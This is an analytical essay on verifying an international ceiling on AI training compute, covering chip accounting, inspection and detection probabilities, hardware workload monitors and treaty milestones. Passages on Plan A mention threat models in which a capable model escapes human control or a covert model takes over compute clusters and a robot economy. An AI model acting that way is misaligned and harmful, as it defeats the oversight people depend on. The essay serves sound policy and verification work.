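Every tenfold cut makes the smallest cluster that inspectors must find ten times smaller. But changing the assumptions about speed and time also makes a tenfold difference, so two governments could sign the same ceiling and disagree about how small a cluster their inspectors had to find. A treaty therefore needs to fix the speed, utilisation and time along with the ceiling, and it's safer to assume values that favour a cheat. Newer chips also reduce the number needed below what the table suggests. Nvidia's B200 has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so about 7,000 B200s could replace the 16,000 H100s.

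The number of checks inspectors must make grows just as fast. Suppose the parties keep a register of 20 million chips, and inspectors pick entries at random and check that each chip is at its registered location. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the probability that n checks find no missing chip is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspectors need about 3/f checks. That is about 3,700 checks if 16,000 chips are missing, 37,000 if 1,600 are missing, and 370,000 if only 160 are.

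Wiesner favoured sampling because inspectors don't have to find every hidden missile, only one or two if there are many. But a missing chip proves little by itself, because chips break and clerks make mistakes, so inspectors would have to follow up on each one. Sampling also can't reveal chips that were never registered.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues from the record of nuclear treaties that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. The preparation includes secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and an initial, incomplete system that governments could quickly extend once they had the will. But this conclusion chiefly concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs that many and one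 at 10²⁵ just about does, but one at 10²⁴ doesn't, so the nuclear record is much weaker support for the last of these cuts than for the first.

### The lowest ceiling inspectors can check

The same formula can run in the other direction, from what inspectors can find to the ceiling they can support. Let D be the largest cluster that could stay hidden at the agreed level of confidence. The verifiable ceiling, V, is the largest training run such a cluster could complete:

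V = D × speed × utilisation × time

Suppose D is 10,000 H100s. With the same speed, utilisation and time as before, V is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 10,000 chips, which inspectors would probably find. These inspectors could not verify a ceiling of 10²⁵, because a cluster of 1,600 chips could break it and they might well miss one six times that size. If the parties have agreed that cuts must wait for verification, the ceiling can fall to 6 × 10²⁵ but no lower until D falls.

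D refers to all the hidden chips that could contribute to one training run, even if they are at different sites. V covers only training, so a hidden cluster too small to break the ceiling could still run a finished model.

D is a judgement about the inspectors, since no one can observe it directly, and it depends on how sure the parties want to be. Suppose an inspectorate would find a hidden cluster of 16,000 chips 80% of the time, and one of 1,600 chips 30% of the time. If the parties insist on 80% confidence, D is 16,000 and V is 10²⁶, but if they accept 30%, D falls to 1,600 and V to 10²⁵. A claim that a ceiling is verifiable is therefore meaningless without a stated confidence level, because a government could claim to verify a much lower ceiling just by accepting less confidence, with no improvement in verification.

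### What a clean year is worth

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what a state believed beforehand. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster, and then inspectors search for a year and find nothing. How much should this reassure the state? By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cluster exists after a clean year is

(prior × chance of missing it) / (prior × chance of missing it + chance that there was nothing to find)

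If inspectors would find the cluster 80% of the time, the probability that it exists after they find nothing is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the probability is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 7%. The state's estimate before the inspection was 10%, so it learns much less from the weaker inspection.

The illustrative detection rates above could describe the same inspectors, working equally well, before and after a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. After the cut they have to look for a much smaller cluster, so finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find.

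A state can still accept the 7% if successful cheating would do it relatively little harm. Under the earlier condition for signing, q < B / (B + H), either inspectorate is good enough if that harm is nine times the benefit of mutual restraint to the state. If the harm is 24 times the benefit, q must be below 4%, which only the better inspectorate can achieve. Since the harm rises with each cut, a state may need a lower q just when its inspectors' odds are getting worse.

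More clean years help, but slowly when inspection is weak. Inspectors with a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster each year would need about four and a half years to provide the reassurance that the better ones provide in one. Even this assumes that each year's chance is independent. If the inspectors missed a cluster for a lasting reason, such as having no right to enter a certain kind of site, they will probably miss it again next year.

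The prior matters just as much. A state that starts out believing there is a 50% chance of a hidden cluster will still put the chance at 17% after a clean year with the better inspectors. So two parties can look at the same inspection record and reasonably disagree about whether it justifies another cut.

These calculations also leave out false alarms. Suppose the better inspectors would wrongly report a cluster in 5% of years when there was none. If a state had thought a violation 10% likely, an alarm would raise its estimate to 64%. Abandoning a treaty at that probability would be reckless, but the parties would be foolish not to investigate. They would need time to do so, and they would have very little if a secret training run were under way.

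### Finding the cluster before the run ends

Verification confidence is the chance of detecting a violation in time to respond, which for a training run means before it ends. A yearly detection rate can greatly overstate that chance.

Suppose again that inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a given cluster within a year, spread evenly over the year. Their chance of finding it during a 180-day run is 55%. If the parties then need 60 days to confirm the finding and act on it, the inspectors have to find the cluster within the first 120 days, and their chance of doing so is 41%. For inspectors with a 30% yearly chance, it is 11%. To have an 80% chance of finding the cluster within those 120 days, inspectors would need a yearly chance of about 99%.

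Each cut in the ceiling also shortens the training run needed to break it. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s takes 180 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 days to reach 10²⁵, and less than two days to reach 10²⁴. No inspectorate will discover a secret cluster, persuade the parties that it is real and organise a response in two days. At low ceilings, a treaty that forbids only the training run is therefore nearly impossible to enforce against anyone with a sizeable hidden cluster. The treaty must also forbid undeclared clusters, so that inspectors can start looking when chips go missing and act before a training run begins.

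For decades, nuclear inspectors have aimed to detect missing material rather than wait for someone to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's goal for plutonium in a directly usable form has been to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb, within about a month. A compute agreement could adopt a similar standard, such as a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 1,600 H100-equivalents within 60 days. Those figures are only an illustration, but a standard needs to specify a quantity, a time and a probability.

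Technical work can establish what inspectors can achieve, but not how much verification is enough. *The politics of verification*, published in 1985 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls "adequate" verification an essentially political or subjective concept. It recounts how President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. According to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. A government could likewise delay a cut in the compute cap by inflating the confidence required, so the parties should agree on that figure early, before either side knows which cut it would delay.

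### The last 1.5% of the chips

The most useful published estimate of how small governments could make D comes from Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues describe it in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They think the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of the few companies that design and make AI chips.

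If verification covers 98.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% comes to 300,000. A government that controlled all of them and could use them together could perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days, enough for 19 runs at 10²⁶ or about 1,900 at 10²⁴. A single run at 10²⁶ would take less than ten days, and one at 10²⁴ a little over two hours.

So locating 98.5% of the chips would not be enough to verify even a ceiling of 10²⁶. The earlier judgement that a run of that size is difficult to hide therefore needs some qualification. A company would struggle to hide one, but a government that had prepared for the agreement might manage it.

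The calculation is a worst case, since some of the missing chips will be broken, scattered among small owners or in other countries. Plan A also estimates how much China could divert if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Out of 20 million chips, that is 20,000 to 280,000, which puts the lowest ceiling inspectors could verify between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even at the low end, they couldn't quite support a ceiling of 10²⁶. To support one of 10²⁴, they would have to reduce the 20,000 missing chips by a factor of more than 100.

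Present-day tracking falls far short of 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median is inferred. The range is also more than four times as wide as Plan A's remainder. The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement, so the estimate indicates how many chips one country can lose track of without the other's help.

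A more basic difficulty is that inspectors can't know they have found 98.5% of the chips unless they know the total to within about 1.5%. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips as about a third of China's compute, which implies a total nearer 2 million. Factory and sales records would narrow the range a great deal. Until inspectors have them, a claim to have found nearly all the chips will rest mostly on an uncertain estimate of the total.

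### Outgrowing the hidden chips

Plan A assumes that some covert compute would remain, and would make it matter less by letting monitored compute grow. In one branch of its scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has some 200 million, a ratio of 1 to 400. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts a covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, the monitored laboratories would keep improving their models under a shared, rising limit on capability.

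Wiesner made the same argument when he kept the permitted force large so that a hidden one would not be decisive, and accepted modest inspection in return. By this reasoning, a low ceiling is the risky choice. In the forum discussion of Plan A, an AI Futures Project author said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under the plan, but might give a great deal in a world that had dismantled its supply of AI chips and frozen its models for ten years.

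Supporters of low ceilings care more about what the best model can do than about who has more chips. If a sufficiently capable model could escape human control, a large legal data centre would not protect against it, and models trained inside the monitored data centres may be dangerous too. In the same discussion, a critic of Plan A proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The critic argued that governments are better at controlling physical objects than at slowing research into algorithms, and put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%. The critic also believed that hidden chips would wear out, mostly within about five years, and that no factories would be left to make replacements.

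The critic added that a covert model might be more dangerous under Plan A, because it would have huge computing clusters and a robot economy to take over. Without these, it would first have to build an industrial base that others could see. On this view, a successful cheater could gain more as monitored compute grows.

The two sides agree on most of the arithmetic and differ over the tolerable ratio, r. Plan A argues that the main danger from a hidden project is that it overtakes everyone else, so the ratio is the right thing to watch. Supporters of low ceilings think a hidden project becomes dangerous at some absolute level of capability, which depends little on the size of the legal projects. On their view, Wiesner's condition becomes U < some fixed number, and increasing P does not help to meet it.

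Each position also depends on an assumption that may be false. Dilution works only if hidden compute doesn't grow with the monitored stock. Suppose the stock rises from 20 million to 200 million chips, and 0.1% of the new chips go missing. This adds 180,000 chips to the hidden stock, enough for 11 more runs at 10²⁶. Even if only 0.01% go missing, those 18,000 chips are enough for one. The plan is to audit chip factories so that new chips go only to monitored sites, but the audits would have to be extraordinarily good. Dilution also requires algorithms to improve slowly, because a covert project can copy a published idea much more easily than it can acquire a million chips.

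A low ceiling requires the parties either to reduce D to a few hundred chips or to accept a limit that a determined government could break. The critic answered that governments frightened enough to dismantle their chip factories wouldn't want to break it. Another participant objected that even a country that thinks AI is very dangerous can gain an advantage from a model more powerful than the agreement allows, so fear would lead the parties to set a lower limit but wouldn't remove the temptation to exceed it.

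A schedule of cuts can't rely on dilution as a substitute for finding hidden chips. V depends on D, not on how many chips are under inspection, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can break a 10²⁵ ceiling whether the monitored stock is 20 million chips or 2 billion. A large monitored stock does help the complying side respond once it discovers the violation, because it could lift its own limit and outbuild the cheat within weeks.

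Wiesner similarly proposed storing surplus weapons in depots under international supervision in the early stages, so that their owners could take them back if the agreement failed. Idle or restricted chips in monitored data centres could serve the same purpose under a low ceiling, and would make a state less afraid of an undetected cluster.

But such a reserve is dangerous if the agreement collapses. Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and again by 2040, and all of it could go into a much faster race if the deal broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, also rates breakdown as a bigger risk than covert projects, and proposes that the parties prepare ways to destroy each other's compute in advance. A reserve under a low ceiling would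 need a similar safeguard, or have to be small enough that neither side could win a race by seizing its own chips first.

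## Choosing milestones that show verification has improved

If a treaty delays cuts until verification is good enough, the parties need a way to judge when that point has been reached. They can't directly observe the largest cluster a rival could hide, but they can count how many factory-shipped chips inspectors have located, or how often inspectors pass a test. A verification milestone is a result of this kind that the parties choose in advance and accept as showing that their checks have reached a stated standard.

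The milestones negotiators can sensibly ask for depend on what verification tools can do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated six example agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which would include a compute ceiling, but could after the five years. The ratings come from analysis rather than experiments, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread a training run across many data centres with little loss, algorithms might improve quickly, and the rules might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. One scheme they consider workable needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that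 every party has checked and trusts, where they can test each other's claims without seeing the underlying data. The five years begin when the serious effort does, so a treaty shouldn't count them from 2025.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey posted on 1 December by a self-described non-expert, reports that tools for verifying AI workloads are still not ready to deploy. It suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to restart. A falling cap would need those tools sooner because it leaves most data centres running from the start.

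### Declarations and the chip balance

Declarations are the cheapest tool and have to come first, because most of the other tools are used to check them. Each government lists the data centres on its territory that hold AI chips, with their location, owner, power supply, and the number and type of chips. Audited company disclosures could supply much of this information. Governments could start as soon as they signed the agreement, and the cost would be mostly clerical.

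A declaration is only a claim, and a government can leave sites out of it. Its main use is to make later discoveries unambiguous, because any undeclared cluster that inspectors find is a violation, whatever its chips were doing.

Inspectors can check the declarations against production, which is concentrated in a handful of firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chip makers would give inspectors the serial number of every AI chip, sellers would record each transfer, and inspectors would match the numbers to the declared stocks and investigate any that were missing. Memory sales provide a cross-check because each model of AI chip uses a known amount of memory.

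Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory is technically feasible today, though they leave legal and commercial obstacles aside. Tracking existing chips is harder. They cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

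The comparison with production comes down to one subtraction:

unaccounted = produced − retired − declared

The table gives two worked examples. Only the production figure of 20.2 million comes from data, and the other figures are invented for illustration. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

| | Using public estimates | Using factory and inspection records |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20,200,000 ± 600,000 | 20,200,000 ± 4,000 |
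| Retired | 600,000 ± 200,000 | 600,000 ± 3,000 |
| Declared | 19,200,000 ± 100,000 | 19,592,000 ± 1,000 |
| Unaccounted | 400,000 ± 640,000 | 8,000 ± 5,100 |

The margin on the last line is the square root of the sum of the squared margins above it. With public figures, the estimate of missing chips ranges from −240,000 to 1,040,000. The true number can't be negative, so the low end only means that the records are wrong somewhere. The high end would be enough for about 65 clusters of 16,000 H100s, each large enough to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. This range is too wide for the parties to tell whether there is a problem.

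The second column is much more useful. At most about 13,100 chips are missing, which is fewer than the 16,000 needed to reach 10²⁶, so the parties could treat the balance as good enough for a ceiling at that level. It isn't good enough for a ceiling of 10²⁵, which takes only 1,600 chips. Even if inspectors found the 8,000 chips estimated to be missing, the margin of 5,100 would still be more than three times that number. A milestone should therefore apply to the top of the range, because a government with poor records could meet one based on the middle by luck.

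The calculation also assumes that the three errors are independent. If one government supplies several of the figures, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and the parties should then add the margins. The total margin would be 8,000 and the top of the range would be 16,000, so the parties would just miss the milestone. The retired chips need particular care, and the safest rule is to subtract a chip only after inspectors have watched it being destroyed.

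Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for plutonium, and in a large reprocessing plant their measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Once the records are good, inspectors can list the particular chips that are missing and look for them, instead of just calculating the total shortfall.

A balance cannot show where a missing chip is or what it is being used for, and it is least accurate for chips sold before anyone kept proper records, which is a reason to start early. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Until the agreement begins, each month's production adds to the chips that inspectors will later have to trace.

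### Inspectors and satellites

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres to count the chips, compare the count with the declaration and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the literature and talked to experts about how to verify three things: where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether the results of model evaluations are genuine. They concluded that most of the methods needed years of research before they could be used, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. A government that doesn't want to wait for new devices can therefore start verification sooner if it is willing to give inspectors more access.

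The number of visits depends on how small a site inspectors have to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, which is probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Visiting each one four times a year would take 1,340 to 5,300 visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar workload, with around 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year on a safeguards budget of roughly €150 million. The same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000, which would require 40,000 to 120,000 visits a year at the same rate. Under a low compute ceiling, the parties would have to move their AI chips into fewer buildings, or rely on random visits and remote equipment.

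Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for between inspections, and inspectors who visit only declared sites won't find undeclared ones. To find those, analysts can search satellite images for buildings with unusually large cooling equipment and ask about any that aren't on the declared list. They can also search electricity records for customers whose consumption is high and hardly varies between day and night. A state can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs the cooperation of another country's utilities to see their records.

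Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well these methods work as the hidden site gets smaller. Using eight published proposals, they sorted verification into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding chips outside it. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. Sites with about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable because their cooling equipment stands out. At 1,000, the equipment resembles that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and at 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

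The 10,000 figure is uncertain. It comes from a single computer classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

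Another weakness of electricity records is that many other businesses also use power around the clock, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A large, steady load is a reason to visit a site, but it doesn't show that AI chips are there.

Satellite and power monitoring could therefore help verify a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, but would add little at 10²⁵. For a similar reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many sites, so that no single building would have to be large.

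### Checking where chips are and what they do

Chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. The method saves inspectors many visits, and a government may prefer it because it only has to reveal a chip's general location.

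Whether location checks are ready depends on what they are for, since a check good enough to discourage smugglers may not satisfy one government about another's chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists the location of chips among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because the result is only as trustworthy as the protection of the secret key. They think the checks probably require chips with better security than existing ones, or an extra processor alongside each chip. A location check also gives no information about a chip that never replies, except that someone should go and look for it.

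The hardest thing to verify is what the chips are used for. In one approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a record of everything its chips did and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 20,000 H100s, observed for 180 days, has 3.6 million chip-days of computing time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 16,000 chips for 180 days, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so a verifier can rule one out by confirming 20% of the centre's work. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it must confirm 92%, and for 10²⁴ more than 99%.

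These figures apply to a single data centre. If developers can combine several, as Harack and colleagues assume, the verifier must add up the unconfirmed time at all of them. For a country with a million monitored H100s, the verifier would have to confirm 98.4% of the chips' work even at 10²⁶, and 99.84% at 10²⁵. A verifier can confirm a fifth of the work by sampling some logs, but confirming 99.84% takes automatic equipment on nearly every machine.

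*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of that equipment. It draws on the literature and interviews with 18 experts, and covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for months at a time. It identifies six largely independent ways of checking, which it calls layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

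Security features inside chips could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip does, but parties might have to replace many existing chips to get them. They could add interception devices and sensors to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but they expect the technical layers to be unreliable against a determined state until researchers make substantial progress.

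If layers of verification fail independently, their chances of missing a violation multiply, so two layers that each detect 70% of violations would together detect 91%. Two devices that both depend on the same inspectors getting into the same building don't fail independently.

Interception devices let a verifier check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. Each device stores the data going into and out of a group of chips. The verifier picks a few moments at random, reruns the declared program on the same input using a computer it trusts, and checks whether the output matches. Scher and Thiergart describe a trusted computer of this kind as "a tall order", because the verifier must trust its results and the operator must trust it not to leak secrets.

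Another favored proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections among themselves but a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send users the text a model writes, but it would make training a large model across several groups inefficient. This limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

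In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later the work is at the pilot stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) described the field as a small group of engineers. One firm, Amodo, is building a system that intercepts data on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of it. Another, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

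The best recent numbers come from a small experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson used a sensor coil around a cable to record 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a graphics processor, or GPU, the usual type of AI chip. He fitted a statistical model only to the current during permitted work, either running a finished AI model or sitting idle, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

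With 188 successes and no failures, the true detection rate for episodes like these is probably above 98%. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs with a sensor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine the signals from many chips or use a second method to dismiss most alarms automatically. The monitor also depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work. Inspectors would notice an incomplete recording because it sets off constant alarms, but a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble, so they would have to supervise the recording themselves.

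Cryptography may eventually replace some of this equipment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and can then prove mathematically that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. Each proof would show that the chips that produced the response were running a declared model at that moment, but it wouldn't account for any other chips.

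The cost of monitoring looks modest compared with what companies spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about Plan A, give an estimate in the single-digit billions for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That estimate is rough at best, because engineers have yet to finish the devices, but a lack of money is unlikely to delay them. Harack and colleagues' five-year timeline and Scher and Thiergart's two-year timeline both assume that people are working hard on the problem, and governments have barely begun.

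### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

Routine checks cover what a government has declared. A challenge inspection lets one party demand a short-notice visit to any place it suspects. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. These inspections need no new technology, and the parties could have them from the first day if they agreed to write them into the treaty.

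The nearest model is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. A member state may demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. By the mid-2020s, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have been satisfied with quieter methods, or reluctant to reveal their intelligence and risk being wrong in public. Either way, the right to demand an inspection is poor evidence that any state will use it.

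The time limit would also need to be shorter for AI. A cluster of 16,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days, so inspectors who have to wait four and a half days would arrive too late. A search that finds nothing clears only the place searched, so the usefulness of these inspections depends on the information that leads inspectors there.

Much of the information would come from people. A whistleblower programme gives staff a confidential way to report violations to the inspectors, and rewards and protects those who do. Baker and colleagues judge these programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but are less sure how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

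Suppose 200 people know about a secret project, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 people it is about 10%. A smaller project can break a lower ceiling, so whistleblowing, like satellite monitoring, becomes less effective as the ceiling falls. The 0.5% figure could also be too high, given how long the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden despite its enormous staff. But those scientists had no protected channel to an international inspectorate, and it is hard to say how many would have used one.

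### Measuring effort and measuring results

Governments often report progress by listing what they have set up, but a government could do everything on such a list without getting any better at finding a hidden cluster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government help to lead a consortium on AI verification, which would provide test facilities, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss methods ranging from sensors to cryptographic proofs. Consortia and conferences like these are sensible ways to get better tools. But if a cut depends on having created an agency and hired its inspectors, it may take effect before the inspectors can do their job.

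The better milestones measure results, such as the share of chips that inspectors have reconciled with production records. Stating how many chips are still missing, with the margin of error, is clearer than giving a percentage, which can mislead because even the last 1.5% of the world's chips is a very large number.

Another measure is the time it takes to resolve an anomaly, such as a chip that fails to report or a building with an unexplained power supply. If the parties have allowed themselves 60 days to confirm a finding and respond to it, they could require inspectors to resolve 95% of anomalies within 30 days and leave none open beyond 60. These limits are better than a target for the average time, because a hundred clerical errors cleared up in a day can hide one serious case that has been open for months. An independent reviewer should reopen some closed cases, or inspectors will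 be tempted to accept weak explanations to meet the deadline.

The most direct measure is the detection rate in blind trials. Someone outside the inspectorate stages a violation, such as removing some chips from a declared site or starting a forbidden type of program, and inspectors try to find it without knowing when or where it was staged. To be 95% confident that inspectors detect at least 90% of violations, the parties need 29 trials with no misses, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If they allow one miss, they need 46 trials. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials with no misses.

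Running many trials is easy for a sensor that works in seconds, and Kimpson's experiment alone had 188 episodes. It is much harder for a search across a whole country, because each trial requires a real cluster in a real building and months of waiting. The parties could run many trials of the parts, such as the cameras and the chip register, but only a few of the whole system. A few successes would leave a lot of doubt, since even five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%.

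Trial results also need to include false alarms, since inspectors could detect every violation by raising an alarm about everything. The people who design the violations should want the inspectors to fail, as in Lucid's arrangement. Researchers need to start by testing their own monitor against tricks they thought of themselves, as Kimpson did, but a rival state would want to try its own tricks.

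The table suggests how a drafter might turn each tool into a milestone for a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Tool | Measure of effort | Measure of result |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Every party has filed a list | Surprise visits to 100 randomly chosen sites find the declared chips at every one |
| Chip balance | Chip makers have agreed to share records | Fewer than 16,000 chips unaccounted for, margin included, in two successive balances |
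| On-site inspection | The agency has hired 500 inspectors | Inspectors notice planted discrepancies in 29 out of 29 blind trials |
| Satellite and power monitoring | The parties share images | Analysts find at least 90% of the large sites in a region for which a neutral body holds the full list |
| Location checks | Chip makers have released the software | At least 99.9% of declared chips answer a surprise request from the right area within a day |
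| Monitoring of use | A prototype works in the laboratory | A hostile test team fails to hide a training run in 29 attempts, and inspectors can investigate every alarm |
| Challenge inspections | The treaty grants the right | Inspectors get inside within 24 hours on each of ten practice demands |
| Whistleblower channels | A reporting line exists | Test reports reach inspectors, and lead to a visit, within a week |

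### Testing a proposed milestone

A good milestone is one that both sides can observe. Suppose the United States announced that its satellites could now find clusters of 5,000 H100s, but wouldn't explain how. China couldn't confirm this, and might suspect that the United States had timed the claim to trigger or delay a cut. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after signing a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to enforce the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country set up instruments at the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Scientists from both countries observed the same explosions, so neither country had to take the other's word for the results. The two countries then agreed on new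 inspection rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. Amodo mentions the experiment as a model for AI.

The milestone should also be hard to meet through paperwork alone. A party can quickly pass a law, publish a list or appoint a director, but it can't show inspectors thousands of chips it doesn't have. Most of the results in the table require someone to find a physical object, or a device to work while someone tries to defeat it.

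Every milestone should specify a cluster size. Inspectors can already detect very large undeclared data centres but not small ones, so a milestone that only requires them to "detect undeclared data centres" could justify almost any ceiling. The size should be based on the next ceiling rather than the current one. A chip count that leaves 13,000 chips unaccounted for is good enough under a ceiling of 10²⁶ but nearly useless as preparation for 10²⁵.

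The hardest part is finding a milestone that no single party can control. A government that dislikes the next cut can delay it by declaring its chips slowly, disputing the count or postponing a trial on its territory. In most treaties, inspectors could discourage this by treating any chips they weren't allowed to see as missing. But if the cut can't happen until inspectors have accounted for the chips, treating more of them as missing delays it further, which may be what the government wants.

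Records from other countries help because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily withhold all of them. The companies that make the chips, memory and machinery are largely in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A trial at a site outside both countries would also be harder to block, but it would reveal less about whether inspectors could find something in China or the United States. A realistic test therefore requires giving the parties some control, which a drafter can limit by using several milestones that depend on different people. The results also have to be certified by someone neither side can overrule.

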